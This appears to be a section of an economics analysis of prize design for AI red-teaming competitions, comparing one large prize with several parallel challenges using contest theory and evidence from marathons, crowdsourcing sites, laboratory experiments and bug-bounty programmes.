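Exclusive contests exist outside AI. According to Körpeoğlu and colleagues, the Gates Foundation ran fourteen contests for health-care ideas in 2016, most in parallel, and allowed each person to submit to only one. InnoCentive, a platform for research problems, lets people enter as many as they like. On four randomly chosen days, 57.4% of people working on its theoretical challenges opened project pages for more than one challenge.

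Red-teaming competitions seem closer to InnoCentive. Gray Swan's general rules for the Arena set no limit on the number of challenges a person may enter, but they allow each person only one registration. This stops someone from entering the same challenge twice under different names. OffSec, a security-training company, similarly forbids entrants in its hacking contest The Gauntlet from using extra accounts to obtain "multiple entries" or claim more than one reward.

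The rules of the 2025 Arena challenge went further and encouraged people to attack several models. Gray Swan counted one break per person for each target behaviour on each model, so repeating a break earned nothing, but producing the same behaviour on another model could score. One person could also win the $300 bounties on several models. People needed at least $100 in total winnings to be paid, but smaller amounts carried over to later competitions, so small winnings from different competitions could add up to a payment.

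Other organisers let or require entrants to attack several targets and rank them on their combined results. In the *Gen AI Red Team Challenge* run by GSMA, the mobile industry's trade association, groups of 20 to 30 people spend 25 minutes on each model, rotating until everyone has tried them all, and are ranked by total successes. The rotation prevents entrants from crowding onto weak models, as they can under a single ranking, though 25 minutes is unlikely to be enough to break a robust model. Microsoft's Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge lets teams solve levels of different difficulty and adds up their points, with more for harder levels.

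Entrants who are allowed to try every model don't necessarily do so. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues studied, participants could switch freely among 13 models, but most models drew only 130 to 160 of the 464 participants, which implies an average of roughly four models each. The organisers had hidden the models' names and made the default choice effectively random, so the interface may explain the even spread across models better than the prizes do.

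The fixed-budget formula extends to people who enter only some of the challenges. If each person enters *k* of the *M* challenges and the pool is large, the best entry in each is worse than in a single challenge by about

(θ/*p*) · ln *k* + α · ln(*M*/*k*).

If each person tries two of the four challenges and the other values stay the same, the loss is 1.04, halfway between 0.69 for full open entry and 1.39 for exclusive entry. An organiser who allows multiple entry but makes each challenge inconvenient to join may therefore get only part of the benefit.

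## Whether the most skilled go where the prize is largest

A red-teamer with time for only one or two challenges must choose among them. In the standard model, the very best people all choose the largest prize, as they did when one challenge offered $75,000 and another $25,000. In other models, skilled people sometimes avoid the largest prize. Economists have also studied how people choose in marathons, on crowdsourcing sites and in the laboratory.

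### When experts avoid one another

Azmat and Möller (2018), in *The Distribution of Talent Across Contests*, divide people into experts and novices. Some contests in their model offer a few large prizes, and others offer more but smaller prizes. Each person enters one contest, sees who else has entered, and decides how hard to work. The hardest workers win. The experts all choose the contests with large prizes only when experts are rare.

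An expert gains from being better only if the contest has fewer rival experts than prizes. Suppose an expert can do a novice's work at half the cost. Novices would spend at most $25,000 worth of effort on a $25,000 prize, so an expert facing only novices can match them for $12,500 and keep the other $12,500. If a second expert enters, the two push each other's effort up until neither can expect to keep anything. If the contest instead has two prizes of $12,500, each of the two experts can expect to keep $6,250, but a third expert would eliminate that gain.

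Which contest is better for an expert therefore depends on how common other experts are. The table assumes 20 people in each contest and the same share of experts in both kinds of contest.

| Chance that a given rival is an expert | Expert's expected gain, one prize of $25,000 | Expert's expected gain, two prizes of $12,500 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $8,520 | $5,910 |
| 5% | $4,720 | $4,720 |
| 10% | $1,690 | $2,630 |

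Experts lower each other's chances of winning when they all enter the same kind of contest, so they divide between the two kinds. When half the contests are of each kind, the equations in Azmat and Möller imply that every expert chooses a single-prize contest only if experts are less than 1.8% of the population. If they are 3%, about 65% of them choose the single prize. If they are 10%, only 44% do, and most experts enter the contests with smaller prizes. Azmat and Möller call this reverse sorting, and in this example it begins when experts exceed 5% of the population.

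Reverse sorting in this model requires the contests to differ in their number of prizes. If each contest has a single prize, more than half of the experts always enter the contest with the larger prize. With prizes of $75,000 and $25,000 and a population that is 10% expert, 63% of experts enter the $75,000 contest.

Similarly, in the standard model, an organiser who offered five equal prizes attracted more of the top quarter of the population than a rival with a single prize, but lost everyone in the top 8%. Azmat and Möller's experts are all equally good, so their model can't separate the top 8% from the rest of the top quarter. An organiser therefore has reason, based on their model, to expect many capable people to avoid a large single prize, but not to expect the very best person to do so.

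When there are few people and luck plays a part, an expert may leave even the larger of two single prizes to novices. Leuven and colleagues describe equilibria of this kind. Suppose one expert and four novices choose between prizes of $70,000 and $30,000, and the expert again works at half a novice's cost. If the novices all choose the $70,000 prize, the expert can take the $30,000 without working. Competing with them would net the expert only $21,600 after the cost of effort. Each novice expects to net about $4,400 and would net $3,300 by challenging the expert for the smaller prize, so nobody gains by switching. This equilibrium requires people to predict each other's choices, and it quickly becomes less likely as the number of experts grows.

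### When the alternative is another contest

An outside job and a rival contest have different effects on who enters. Morgan, Sisak and Várdy (2015), in *The Ponds Dilemma*, study the choice between competing for more money against tougher opposition and competing for less money against weaker opposition. In their model, a large population chooses between two contests. A person's result is their ability plus luck, and they win a prize if the result reaches the contest's standard. The standard settles where the number of winners equals the number of prizes.

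Suppose challenge A pays each winner $30,000 and challenge B pays $25,000. The larger prizes attract more competition, so A has the higher standard. Assume that A's standard is 1.2 points above a middling entrant's ability, that B's is 1.0 points above it, and that luck is normally distributed with a standard deviation of one point. The expert in the table is three points better than the middling entrant, and the novice is two points worse.

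| | Chance of winning A | Chance of winning B | Expected prize in A | Expected prize in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 96.4% | 97.7% | $28,920 | $24,430 |
| Middling entrant | 11.5% | 15.9% | $3,450 | $3,970 |
| Novice | 0.07% | 0.13% | $21 | $34 |

If B were the only challenge and everyone could earn $2,000 elsewhere, the novice would stay out, the middling entrant would gain slightly by entering, and the expert would gain more than $22,000. Entry rises with ability, as in the standard model when everyone has the same outside option.

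The pattern changes when the alternative to B is A. The expert will almost certainly win in either challenge, so they prefer the larger prize. The middling entrant is close enough to both standards that the difference between them matters, and does better in B. The novice has almost no chance in either. People also have personal reasons for preferring one contest, such as its subject or platform. A gap of $4,500 will outweigh most of these reasons, but a gap of $13 won't, so novices divide about evenly. The share of people who choose A therefore starts at about half among novices, falls as ability rises, and then rises again towards the top. The standard model had a weaker version of this pattern, in which everyone below the very top slightly favoured the smaller of two prizes.

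A larger prize can therefore lower the average ability of a contest's entrants. Suppose experts have a skill of 10, middling people 6 and novices 2. Challenge A has the larger prize and attracts all ten experts, ten of the 60 middling people and half of the 100 novices. Challenge B gets the other 50 middling people and 50 novices. Average skill is 3.7 in A and 4.0 in B, although A has every expert. The effect is much smaller in the example that Morgan and colleagues calculate. Entrants' average ability is 0.023 standard deviations below the population mean in the contest with 10% larger prizes, and 0.020 above it in the other contest. An organiser who wants experts would do better to count them than to compare average skill.

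Morgan and colleagues first derive these results for people who don't choose their effort, then show that the same patterns hold when people do choose it, provided the two contests are fairly similar.

### Evidence on which contest people choose

#### Marathons

Azmat and Möller tested their model on professional marathon runners, who typically run two marathons a year and so give up many races for each one they enter. The 2013 version of their paper covers the top 20 finishers in 35 marathons between 1986 and 2009. The Berlin, Boston, Chicago, London and New York marathons had an average prize budget of $221,689, compared with $26,371 for the other races. These five were also more likely to concentrate the money on the leading places.

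Finishing times are a poor measure of ability here, because people may run faster when there is more to win. Azmat and Möller used the arrival of East African runners instead. By 2009, 88 of the 100 fastest men were from Kenya or Ethiopia, so the number of East Africans in a race is a good guide to the strength of the opposition. Azmat and Möller tested how the top 100 runners from everywhere else responded to them.

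Those runners preferred races with more prize money and fewer East Africans. One additional East African among the previous year's top 20 put them off as much as a $6,250 cut in the race's prize budget. Concentrating the money on the top places attracted them if they expected weak opposition but deterred them if they expected strong opposition. In the estimates that account for each race's permanent attractions, it began to deter them when East Africans had taken about six to eight of the previous year's top 20 places. East African participation also deterred them when Azmat and Möller used only the changes in participation that they could predict from rainfall and commodity prices in Kenya and Ethiopia, which are unrelated to the appeal of a particular race.

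When East African runners' share of the field rose by 10%, the proportion of them who chose one of the five major races fell by roughly 10% to 13%. This supports the prediction that sorting weakens as experts become more common. Azmat and Möller present a full reversal of sorting only as a possibility.

Strong runners still liked large prizes. The top 100 men from outside East Africa ran 38% of their races in the five major marathons, which made up only about 15% of the races in the data. In 2009, about 40% of prize winners couldn't have won more in any other marathon with the same performance. None of four equal red-teaming challenges would stand out as the London marathon does, so the finding that carries over is runners' reluctance to face strong opponents, which would tend to spread experts across the challenges.

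#### Paid tasks on Taskcn

Users of the Chinese site Taskcn also chose which contests to enter, and DiPalantino and Vojnovic found that participation rose with the reward. A small share of users won most often, with 122 people taking half the wins in one category. But requesters on Taskcn set their own rewards, and *Crowdsourcing with All-Pay Auctions* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2014) cites a study of 157 tasks in which those needing more skill also paid more. Data of this kind therefore can't show whether money alone attracts more skilled people.

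Liu and colleagues therefore assigned rewards at random. In June 2009 they posted 120 translation tasks and 28 programming tasks on Taskcn. Half paid 100 yuan, about $15 at the time, and half paid 300 yuan for work of similar difficulty. Raters who didn't know the purpose of the study then scored the entries.

Tripling the reward brought in about ten more entries for each translation task, but seven of them were machine translations or copies of earlier entries. The other three were valid, which is still more than the 1.1 extra people that the logarithmic law predicts. One explanation may be that 100 yuan barely paid for an honest translation. Another may be that people on Taskcn could enter several tasks, so a good translator could enter a better-paid task without giving up the others.

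Valid translations also scored a third of a point higher on a seven-point scale when the reward was larger. The better-paid tasks had attracted people whose work was better throughout the experiment. The programming tasks showed the same increase in entries, but the difference in quality was too small to distinguish from chance.

Liu and colleagues also posted a very good translation early in some of the tasks, where other users could read it. This reduced valid entries by about 1.3 per task. Good translators were disproportionately likely to stay away, while machine translations were still submitted. An organiser who shows an outstanding early result on a public leaderboard may therefore drive off the people most able to beat it. They can move to another challenge if there are several equal ones, but may leave altogether if there is only one.

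The test of rewards is less informative about equal prizes because it compared larger and smaller rewards available at the same time. But it suggests that an organiser who cuts a prize can lose skilled people to better-paid work elsewhere.

#### Students and laboratory subjects

In an earlier field experiment that Leuven and colleagues summarise, first-year economics students at the University of Amsterdam chose among three contests, with prizes of €5,000, €3,000 and €1,000. The student with the best exam result in each contest won its prize. Students with better school grades in mathematics were more likely to choose the largest prize, but sorting was far from complete, since some of them chose the smallest prize and some weaker students chose the €5,000 contest.

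*A Designer's Choice Between Single-Prize and Parallel Tournaments* (Buyukboyaci, 2016) reports a laboratory experiment with two contestants, each of whom has either high ability (a low cost of effort) or low ability (a high cost) and knows only their own. In some rounds they compete for a single prize, and in others each chooses between a high-prize and a low-prize contest. High-ability subjects entered the high-prize contest less often than the theory predicts, and low-ability subjects more often. The design first appeared in the thesis *Essays on Contests, Coordination Games, and Matching* (Büyükboyacı Hanay, 2013), where Büyükboyacı Hanay suggests that subjects may have misjudged their chances or disliked risk.

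In both experiments, the larger prize attracted able people, but not reliably. If red-teamers behave the same way, an organiser who offers no single largest prize loses less than the standard model implies. However, neither experiment offered equal prizes, and students choosing among three exam prizes have less experience with such decisions than professional marathon runners do.

### Evidence on effort after entry

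Several other findings concern how hard people work once they enter a contest. They matter here because splitting the money changes the prize and the number of rivals each entrant faces, even if everyone still takes part.

In the Taskcn experiment, translations were better on the 300-yuan tasks because better translators entered them. Liu and colleagues found no sign that anyone tried harder for the larger reward, since entries by the same person were of nearly the same quality at both rewards. Morgan and colleagues report a similar result for the Amsterdam students, whose choice of contest mattered more than any change in their effort. The standard model predicts nearly the opposite when a challenge is split into equal ones: the same skilled people enter, and the best of them work less.

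This is a weak test of that prediction because the two rewards on Taskcn were about $29 apart, and there isn't much more to do once a translation is accurate. But a red-teamer can always try another attack. Marathon runners can also do better by trying harder, and Azmat and Möller found that top runners ran faster when a race had more prize money and when it gave a larger share to the leaders.

Evidence on whether strong rivals improve performance is mixed. The same runners ran faster when more top runners were around them, although having a fast group to run with may explain some of the gain. On Topcoder, competitors did worse against strong opponents.

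*Motives, Gender, and Experience* (2025) compares 1,677 coders in 38 matches, using the skill rating cutoff that separates Topcoder's two levels of competition. Coders just above and just below the cutoff are nearly equal in skill but face very different opponents. Performance was 20% lower on average against the stronger opponents, and the drop was larger for women and for more experienced coders. The coders didn't choose their opponents, so the study is evidence only about effort. It applies fairly directly to equal challenges, because if a star can enter only one of four, people in the other three avoid the discouragement of competing against the star.

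The effect of adding rivals seems to depend on how hard the problem is. *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) studied contests on Topcoder. According to Liu and colleagues' summary, more competitors lowered the average quality of solutions to easier problems and raised it for harder ones. This finding doesn't depend on unequal prizes, so it also applies when a split cuts the field from 20 people to five. It favours a large field for a robust model and smaller fields for weak ones.

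Two experiments directly compared a single contest with parallel ones. Hakimov, in *Contests at the workplace with and without prize selection*, ran contests among 302 workers at a Russian microcredit company. In one design, everyone competed for all the prizes. In the other, workers had to choose a prize beforehand and competed only with those who had chosen the same one. The parallel contests led to more effort, mainly from less able workers, a gain that theory did not predict. This is the most encouraging result for an organiser who wants to split the money, but because the participants already worked for the firm, the experiment can't show how many outsiders would have gone elsewhere.

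In Büyükboyacı Hanay's laboratory experiment, parallel contests earned the organiser more than a single contest when abilities differed greatly, and less when they were similar. In the earlier examples, wide differences in skill made splitting more harmful. The results differ because Büyükboyacı Hanay's organiser chooses how much to spend and counts prize money as a cost. A much weaker person will compete for a single prize only if it is very large, so the organiser can get that person's work more cheaply by offering a separate, low prize. An organiser with a fixed $100,000 saves nothing this way and may not need the weaker person's work.

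### When all the prizes are equal

If the four challenges are identical, theories of sorting predict that skilled people will spread evenly across them. In *The Ponds Dilemma*, half the people at every level of ability enter each of two identical contests, and the standard model gives the same even division among four. But Morgan and colleagues find that more accurate judging attracts stronger people, who have more to lose from an unlucky result, and puts off weaker ones, who need some luck to win. Four developers who each pay $25,000 could therefore attract different people if one of them has a less reliable judge.

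Even if skilled people divide evenly on average, two of the best can still end up in the same challenge by chance. This is less likely in a small community where people know each other. Morgan and colleagues note that when two people of similar ability choose between two winner-take-all contests with slightly different prizes, they enter different ones to avoid competing hard against each other. Early registration can help people split up in this way. According to Liu and colleagues, Archak (2010) found that highly rated Topcoder contestants tend to sign up early, which deters others from entering. If the challenges are equal, those others lose nothing by entering a different one.

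Azmat and Möller's reasoning also applies to whether experts would prefer four equal challenges to one large one. Suppose again that an expert works at half a novice's cost, and compare one $100,000 challenge of 20 people with four $25,000 challenges of five people each. If 2% of people are experts, an expert can expect to gain about $34,100 from the large challenge and $11,500 from a small one. If 10% are experts, the expected gains are about $6,800 from the large challenge and $8,200 from a small one, so an expert with a $7,500 offer elsewhere would turn down the large challenge but enter a small one. In this example, splitting the money makes taking part more attractive to experts only when they make up more than about 9% of the population.

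#### A larger prize elsewhere

Equal challenges still compete with other organisers' contests, one of which may offer the largest prize. Suppose another sponsor runs a $75,000 challenge at the same time. Twenty people with no outside option may each enter only one challenge, and the winner of each challenge receives its whole prize.

In the standard model, if the organiser offers one prize of $100,000, the most skilled 1.5% of the population all enter its contest and everyone else divides almost evenly between the two sponsors. If the organiser instead splits the money into four prizes of $25,000, the most skilled 5.6% all enter the other sponsor's contest.

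| | One challenge of $100,000 | Four challenges of $25,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the best of the 20 people enters | 63% | 25% |
| Average entrants from the top quarter of the population | 2.6 | 3.1 |
| Average entrants in total | 10.1 | 15.3 |

Splitting the prize money brings in more people, and slightly more skilled people, but makes the organiser much less likely to get the best person. Without the other sponsor, that person would have entered whether or not the money was split. An organiser who wants to split the money and still get the best person could hold its challenges when no larger contest is running, or let people enter them as well as the rival's.

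## Where bug-bounty and red-team communities depart from the model

The standard model assumes that entrants are strangers to one another, have the same outside option and care only about prize money. These assumptions may not fit red-teamers. Most of the evidence below comes from bug bounties, which have a longer history than red-teaming challenges and much better records. But bug bounties have no closing date or fixed budget, so results about reports per month apply only roughly to a two-week challenge.

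### What entrants know about each other

In the model, people know how common experts are but not whether any have entered. Regular red-teamers know more, because many organisers publish leaderboards, as CrowdStrike does for *Agents of Chaos*, and a few participants account for much of the success. Sridhar and Ng (2021), in *Hacking for good*, cite a figure that the top 7% of participants on HackerOne, the largest bug-bounty platform, submit nearly 40% of the valid reports.

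Fewer people would enter if they knew everyone else's skill and could see who had entered before starting work. Suppose each person has an outside option of $1,000. The second-best person in a winner-take-all challenge can expect to gain nothing by entering, because the best can outdo them with less effort, so they and everyone less skilled do better to take the $1,000. One challenge of $100,000 then gets a single entrant, and four challenges of $25,000 get four in total. When skill was private, the numbers were 4.6 and 12.9. Splitting the money still raises total entry, but each entrant now wins by doing only the minimum that the rules require.

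Real communities fall somewhere in between. A leaderboard shows who did well against earlier models, but not who has time to compete this month. Strong newcomers also appear without warning. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) reports that when Google raised its bug bounties in July 2024, it gained a small group of very productive newcomers, none of whom had transferred from its other bounty programmes.

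### Whether they coordinate

In the model, people choose at random among identical challenges, so strong entrants often end up competing with each other. DiPalantino and Vojnovic point out that two people facing two contests could each enter a different one and win it without effort.

Suppose only two red-teamers are interested, each with skill drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. They produce about 33,300 units of effort for a single $100,000 prize. If the organiser instead offers two $50,000 prizes and they choose between them at random, they produce about 8,300 units, because half the time they choose different prizes. If they agree to take one each, they produce nothing and still collect the full $100,000.

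Neither person gains by breaking this agreement, since that would mean giving up an uncontested prize to compete for another. With a single prize, one of them would have to hold back and trust the other to share the money afterwards, and would be tempted to compete after all. Splitting the budget into several prizes therefore makes collusion easier.

The Arena's community is too large to coordinate as a whole. Kahn put it at about 15,000 people, based on participation in its Discord channel. But the few who can break a robust model could coordinate just by telling each other which challenge they plan to enter.

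Experience with bug bounties suggests that such coordination may be rare. Sridhar and Ng describe bug hunters as working largely alone, with little or no coordination to avoid duplicate reports. They seem not to divide up the work, even though they would benefit from doing so because only the first person to report a flaw earns the bounty. If they did coordinate, effort would be more likely to fall than entry, because skilled people would keep more of the prize money and have more reason to take part. An organiser can limit the damage by paying only for breaks that meet a stated standard, even when the winner has no competition.

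### When the first to succeed wins

In the standard model, the organiser ranks everyone at the end and pays the people who did the most. Some red-teaming offers work more like a bug bounty and pay whoever succeeds first. According to a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *資安業者懸賞萬美元徵求駭客破解AI防護工具* (2026), the security company Cato Networks offered $10,000 in November 2026 to each of the first three people to defeat AgentSense, its tool for protecting AI agents. *Agents of Chaos* used a ranking instead. Cyber Daily reported that entrants could replay scenarios to improve their scores and that the leaders at the end of each stage won cash, so someone who started slowly could still win a prize.

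*Crowdsearch* (Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Pitsuwan, 2023) presents a formal model that suits this kind of race. Each person knows their own cost of searching for a flaw and decides only whether to search. Anyone who searches finds the flaw with probability *q*. The organiser gives a prize *V* to a randomly chosen successful searcher, which stands in for paying the first person to find the flaw. People search if their cost is below a cut-off equal to the expected winnings from searching.

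In a very large pool, the only people who search are those whose cost is close to the lowest in the population, *c*. Their average number, *κ*, solves

*c* = *V* · (1 − *e*^(−*qκ*))/*κ*.

The expression in brackets is the chance that at least one searcher succeeds, so the right-hand side is the organiser's expected payout divided by the number of searchers. Each searcher just breaks even.

The table applies this formula to the $100,000 budget with a search cost of $1,000. It assumes that each challenge has one target, all targets are equally hard, and each person enters one challenge.

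| One searcher's chance of success | Searchers, one challenge of $100,000 | Searchers in total, four challenges of $25,000 | Chance of a break in each of the four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | Nearly 100% |
| 10% | 100 | 89 | 89% |
| 5% | 99 | 37 | 37% |
| 2% | 80 | 0 | 0% |

Splitting the budget nearly tripled total entry in the standard model with an outside option, but it never increases entry in a race, because the searchers' combined costs equal the organiser's expected payout and smaller prizes are more likely to go unclaimed. The loss is small for easy targets. If each searcher has a 10% chance of success, splitting reduces entry from 100 searchers to 89, but the organiser can expect breaks on 3.6 targets instead of one. If the chance is 2%, nobody searches for a $25,000 prize, because even someone searching alone can expect to win only $500, which is less than the cost of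 trying. A $100,000 prize would attract 80 people and produce a break about 80% of the time.

The standard model lacks this danger because a person who enters alone always wins. In a race, a lone searcher can still fail, so the prize must be large enough to compensate for that risk. A more robust AI model therefore requires a larger minimum prize to attract anyone.

Skilled people are the last to leave the hard target. If nobody else is searching, someone with a 20% chance of breaking it can expect $5,000 from the $25,000 prize, and would enter at a cost of $1,000. Gersbach and colleagues prove more generally that people with a better chance of success will search at a higher cost. A split could therefore leave the challenge on a robust model to a few experts, if they have no better use for their time.

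A larger crowd can also make success less likely. In one of Gersbach and colleagues' examples, nearly everyone's cost is close to the value of the prize, and the chance of a find falls from 31.1% with two people invited to 29.2% with four before starting to rise again. Each extra rival lowers the highest cost at which searching is worthwhile, and when many people's costs are just below that level, a small drop makes many of them give up. This is a weak reason to divide the crowd among several challenges, because the fall in the chance of a find is small. Gersbach and colleagues also show that it doesn't occur when the object is hard enough to find, so it has little bearing on robust models.

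They also find that a single prize gives the best chance that somebody succeeds. Cato offered three prizes totaling $30,000, so a person who is the only one to defeat its tool earns $10,000 instead of the full amount. The smaller reward makes a difficult search less attractive. Three prizes make more sense for a company that wants to learn about several weaknesses, and Cato planned to use everything the challenge revealed to strengthen the tool.

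*Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch* (2024) proposes another way for organisers to keep people searching, which is to insert artificial flaws into the system under test. A searcher who has little hope of finding a real flaw might still have a fair chance of finding a planted one. It is less obvious how an organiser would plant flaws in an AI model, which developers train rather than write line by line.

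### What skilled people can earn elsewhere

The standard entry model gives everyone the same outside option, but the best security researchers have several sources of income. *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties* (Ticong, 2026) reports that in November 2026 OpenAI raised its top bug bounty to nearly $172,000 for exceptional critical flaws. One such bounty exceeds the whole $100,000 budget. OpenAI also planned a security sprint with outside researchers, which could take up some of the same people's time.

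Few people will earn the top bounty, so its effect on entry depends on how likely a person is to get it. The star in the earlier example would net $90,000 from the single challenge, or $22,500 from one of four exclusive challenges. If she could spend the same two weeks looking for a flaw worth $172,000, she would skip the single challenge only if her chance of finding one was above 52%, but she would skip one of the four smaller challenges if that chance was above 13%.

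The second figure seems much more plausible for an exceptional person, although finding a critical security flaw and breaking an AI model may require different skills.

Companies also pay to keep good people. Sridhar and Ng describe a Google programme that gives established bug hunters a high retainer for taking part regularly, with bonuses for performance. Jack Cable, a leading researcher on HackerOne, told them he found the arrangement attractive. In red-teaming, public challenges can lead to other work for the winners. Gray Swan runs private arenas with vetted participants for AI developers, and Kahn reported that the company's relaunched platform gives top performers a route into real-world testing work. Someone who does well in this year's public challenge may therefore have a better alternative to entering next year's.

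How many such people a split would lose depends on how strongly they respond to money.

### How bug hunters respond to money

Sridhar and Ng estimated this response from more than 3,800 monthly observations of bounty programmes in HackerOne's records for August 2014 to January 2020. They tried to separate cause from effect with statistical methods, such as using public data breaches to help explain why new companies joined. The elasticity of supply was between 0.1 and 0.2 at the median, so a 10% increase in the average bounty brought only 1% to 2% more valid reports.

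By their estimates, a programme that gets the median of four valid reports a month would still get about three if it cut its bounties by three-quarters. Four programmes paying these smaller bounties would together get about three times as many reports as the original one, if they didn't take people from each other. On this evidence, splitting the money seems to be good value.

But a count of valid reports gives a trivial flaw the same weight as a disastrous one. Sridhar and Ng had no measure of severity and thought this probably made their estimate too low. HackerOne's programme managers also told them that newcomers, who want exposure, care little about the size of the bounty, while the best hackers care more because they have other opportunities.

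In July 2024, Google raised its maximum reward for flaws in its most sensitive systems from $31,337 to $101,010 and left rewards for the least sensitive ones unchanged. This let Wang and colleagues examine the better reports separately. They studied 957 bugs that 487 people reported between January 2023 and December 2024, including the six months after the increase.

Total bugs per month rose by about 37%. Bugs labelled "high merit", which reviewers use for reports of exceptional quality, tripled from 1.5 to 4.7 a month. Their average reward rose from about $5,100 to $13,000. High-severity bugs rose less, from 9.9 to 15.3 a month, although their average reward more than tripled. Two other Google programmes that had not changed their rewards showed no significant changes in either category.

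These figures allow a rough estimate of how splitting would affect better work. If a pay cut has the opposite effect to the increase, and a given percentage change in reward always has the same effect, four programmes that each paid a quarter as much would together receive about 2.4 times as many high-severity bugs as one programme at full pay, but about 25% fewer high-merit ones.

The guess about high-merit reports could easily be wrong, because the study's monthly numbers are small and its 95% confidence interval for the elasticity runs from 0.36 to 5.39. At the lower end, the split would increase high-merit reports too. Other events in 2024 may also have contributed to the results, though Wang and colleagues knew of no major change at competing programmes. The results still give an organiser good reason not to judge a split by the total number of breaks.

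#### Professionals and everyone else

The increase brought Google a few very productive newcomers, but the number of first-time participants each month stayed about the same. Veterans also accounted for a larger share of the high-merit reports and of the bugs in the most sensitive systems, which suggests that they shifted to harder targets.

Wang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing professional researchers, for whom bug hunting is a major source of income, from incidental ones, who come across flaws while using a product or as a hobby. Incidental researchers, who are the majority, need enough money to make writing a report worthwhile, but paying them more than that has little effect. Higher rewards may lead professionals to work harder or move from another company's programme, although the data don't show where Google's productive newcomers came from.

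If red-teamers divide in the same way, an organiser could split a prize and see almost no change in attendance, even if several professionals had left, because the hobbyists would keep coming for the challenge itself. Some hobbyists are very good, as the Melbourne lawyer who topped the original Arena shows, so an organiser can't treat everyone without a financial motive as a novice.

In Gersbach and colleagues' model, if some people have no cost of searching, or enjoy it enough to offset the cost, the chance that someone finds the flaw approaches 100% as the crowd grows, however small the prize. If even the most willing person has a positive cost, the chance levels off below 100%. But this assumes that hobbyists can find the flaw, an assumption that becomes less reliable as AI models become more robust.

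A large challenge might offer more prestige as well as more money. *Merchants of vulnerabilities* (2024) models competition between ethical and criminal hackers and includes reputation as a reward that interacts with bounties. It finds that higher bounties raise ethical hackers' effort and their chance of discovering a flaw first. But there is little sign that a famous name alone attracts many more reports. Sridhar and Ng used Twitter followers to measure how well known each company was, and found that a company at the 75th percentile received only about 0.09 more valid reports a month than one at the 25th. An organiser probably shouldn't count on the fame of a single large event to make up for its other disadvantages.

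### A pool that grows and shrinks

The standard model assumes a fixed pool of people. Four new challenges might attract people who would not have joined if there were only one, or draw people away from other challenges.

Studies of HackerOne disagree about which effect is larger. In *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016) examined 35 public programmes and found that an existing programme received about 1.2 fewer reports for each new programme that opened that month. Sridhar and Ng, who had more data and included private programmes, estimated a loss of only 0.07 reports, too small to distinguish from zero. They argue that the earlier result may confuse cause and effect, because companies may decide to join when existing programmes are doing well. They attribute their own result to HackerOne recruiting more people, and getting them to spend more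 time on the platform, as the number of programmes grew.

A platform has years to recruit this way, but the organiser of a two-week challenge does not. Four challenges that open on the same day will probably compete for people who are already active, as Maillart and colleagues found.

Their study also helps explain why people move between programmes. People find the easy flaws in a new target first, and after that their chance of finding another falls faster than the rewards rise. The expected payoff from each further bug therefore falls within a programme, but it rises slightly for people who spread their work over many programmes. This favours letting red-teamers enter more than one challenge, since someone who has run out of ideas on one model may have new ideas for another.

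Dividing a crowd may only slightly reduce the total number of bugs it finds. Maillart and colleagues found that a programme with twice as many participants uncovered about 2.14 times as many bugs. If the same relationship held when an organiser split one crowd equally among four targets, the four groups together would find 13% fewer bugs than the undivided crowd. This estimate is rough because programmes with more participants may also have had more flaws to find.

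The supply of capable red-teamers also changes over time. Fredrikson believes it has shrunk, and he told Kahn that the wider Arena community would be shrinking too if Gray Swan hadn't worked hard to keep people engaged. But he thought an undergraduate from a non-technical field could become fairly competent without years of experience. The new Arena runs beginner challenges between major competitions and offers training certificates that people can use to show their skills.

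Mårten Mickos, then HackerOne's chief executive, told Sridhar and Ng that building a strong reputation takes at least two to three years, and that companies with less money can benefit from talented people who are still building theirs.

A fixed pool of experts is therefore a reasonable assumption for a single two-week event, but less so for a company that runs challenges every year. Several small challenges give more people a realistic chance of winning, and some of the winners may stay and become experts. The standard model leaves out this benefit because it ends when the organiser pays the prizes.

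Organisers can also choose who may enter. When HackerOne last published the figures, 79% of its programmes were private, or invitation-only. Sridhar and Ng report that public programmes engaged 3.5 times as many people as private ones but received roughly ten times as many invalid reports. An organiser who invites a fixed list of experts to four challenges knows who might come, and can ask them in advance whether a smaller prize would deter them.

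### When software does part of the work

The standard model measures effort by its cost to a person, but AI tools can now do some of the work. If these tools cut the cost of any given amount of work to a tenth for everyone, entry and the total cost of effort would stay the same, as they did when the cost curve changed. Entrants would produce ten times as much work with linear costs and about three times as much with quadratic costs.

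Tools are unlikely to help everyone equally. If they help novices catch up with experts, splitting the money will reduce total effort less. If experts get more out of the tools, the gap at the top will widen, and a few people will have more to lose when the organiser cuts the prize.

#### Floods of weak entries

AI tools have made it much easier to submit a bad bug-bounty report. Bugcrowd, a large platform, reported that its queue grew by 334% in three weeks (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026, *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era*). The software project curl ended its bounty in January 2026 after a flood of AI-generated reports.

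Other organisers have made it harder to take part. Immunefi limits new researchers to one report a day until they have earned a payment. Cantina requires a deposit, which it keeps if the report is spam. The Node.js programme on HackerOne blocks newcomers who have no track record.

These rules can drive away experts as well. Oyama and colleagues added a fixed cost of participation to the race in *Merchants of vulnerabilities*. Experts join until the expected gain from searching just covers that cost. In their main numerical example, stricter rules cut the number of experts from about 26 to 9. Those who remain search harder, but not enough to make up for those who leave, so criminals find more of the severe flaws first.

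Whether the company benefits depends on how much it spends on sorting reports. If reports cost nothing to process, its total costs rise by 9%. At a moderate processing cost they barely change, and at a high enough one they fall. These results come from a model with chosen parameter values, not from a count of experts who left. But curl's maintainer acknowledged, months before closing the bounty, that even a lower reward would put off some highly skilled professionals.

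Entry rules add to entrants' set-up work, which already matters more when prizes are small. Anyone who splits a budget across several challenges should therefore avoid giving each one its own registration checks and proof requirements. Red-teaming challenges may need fewer such rules than bug bounties, because an automatic judge can reject a failed attempt at almost no cost.

#### Unattended agents and automated attackers

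Software might eventually let one person take part in many challenges at once, which would make the limit on people's time matter less. The Arena's rules make this harder. Kahn reported that a human must drive each agent under test and that Gray Swan bars anyone who ignores a misbehaving agent. An expert's attention therefore remains scarce there, even if AI tools make each hour more productive.

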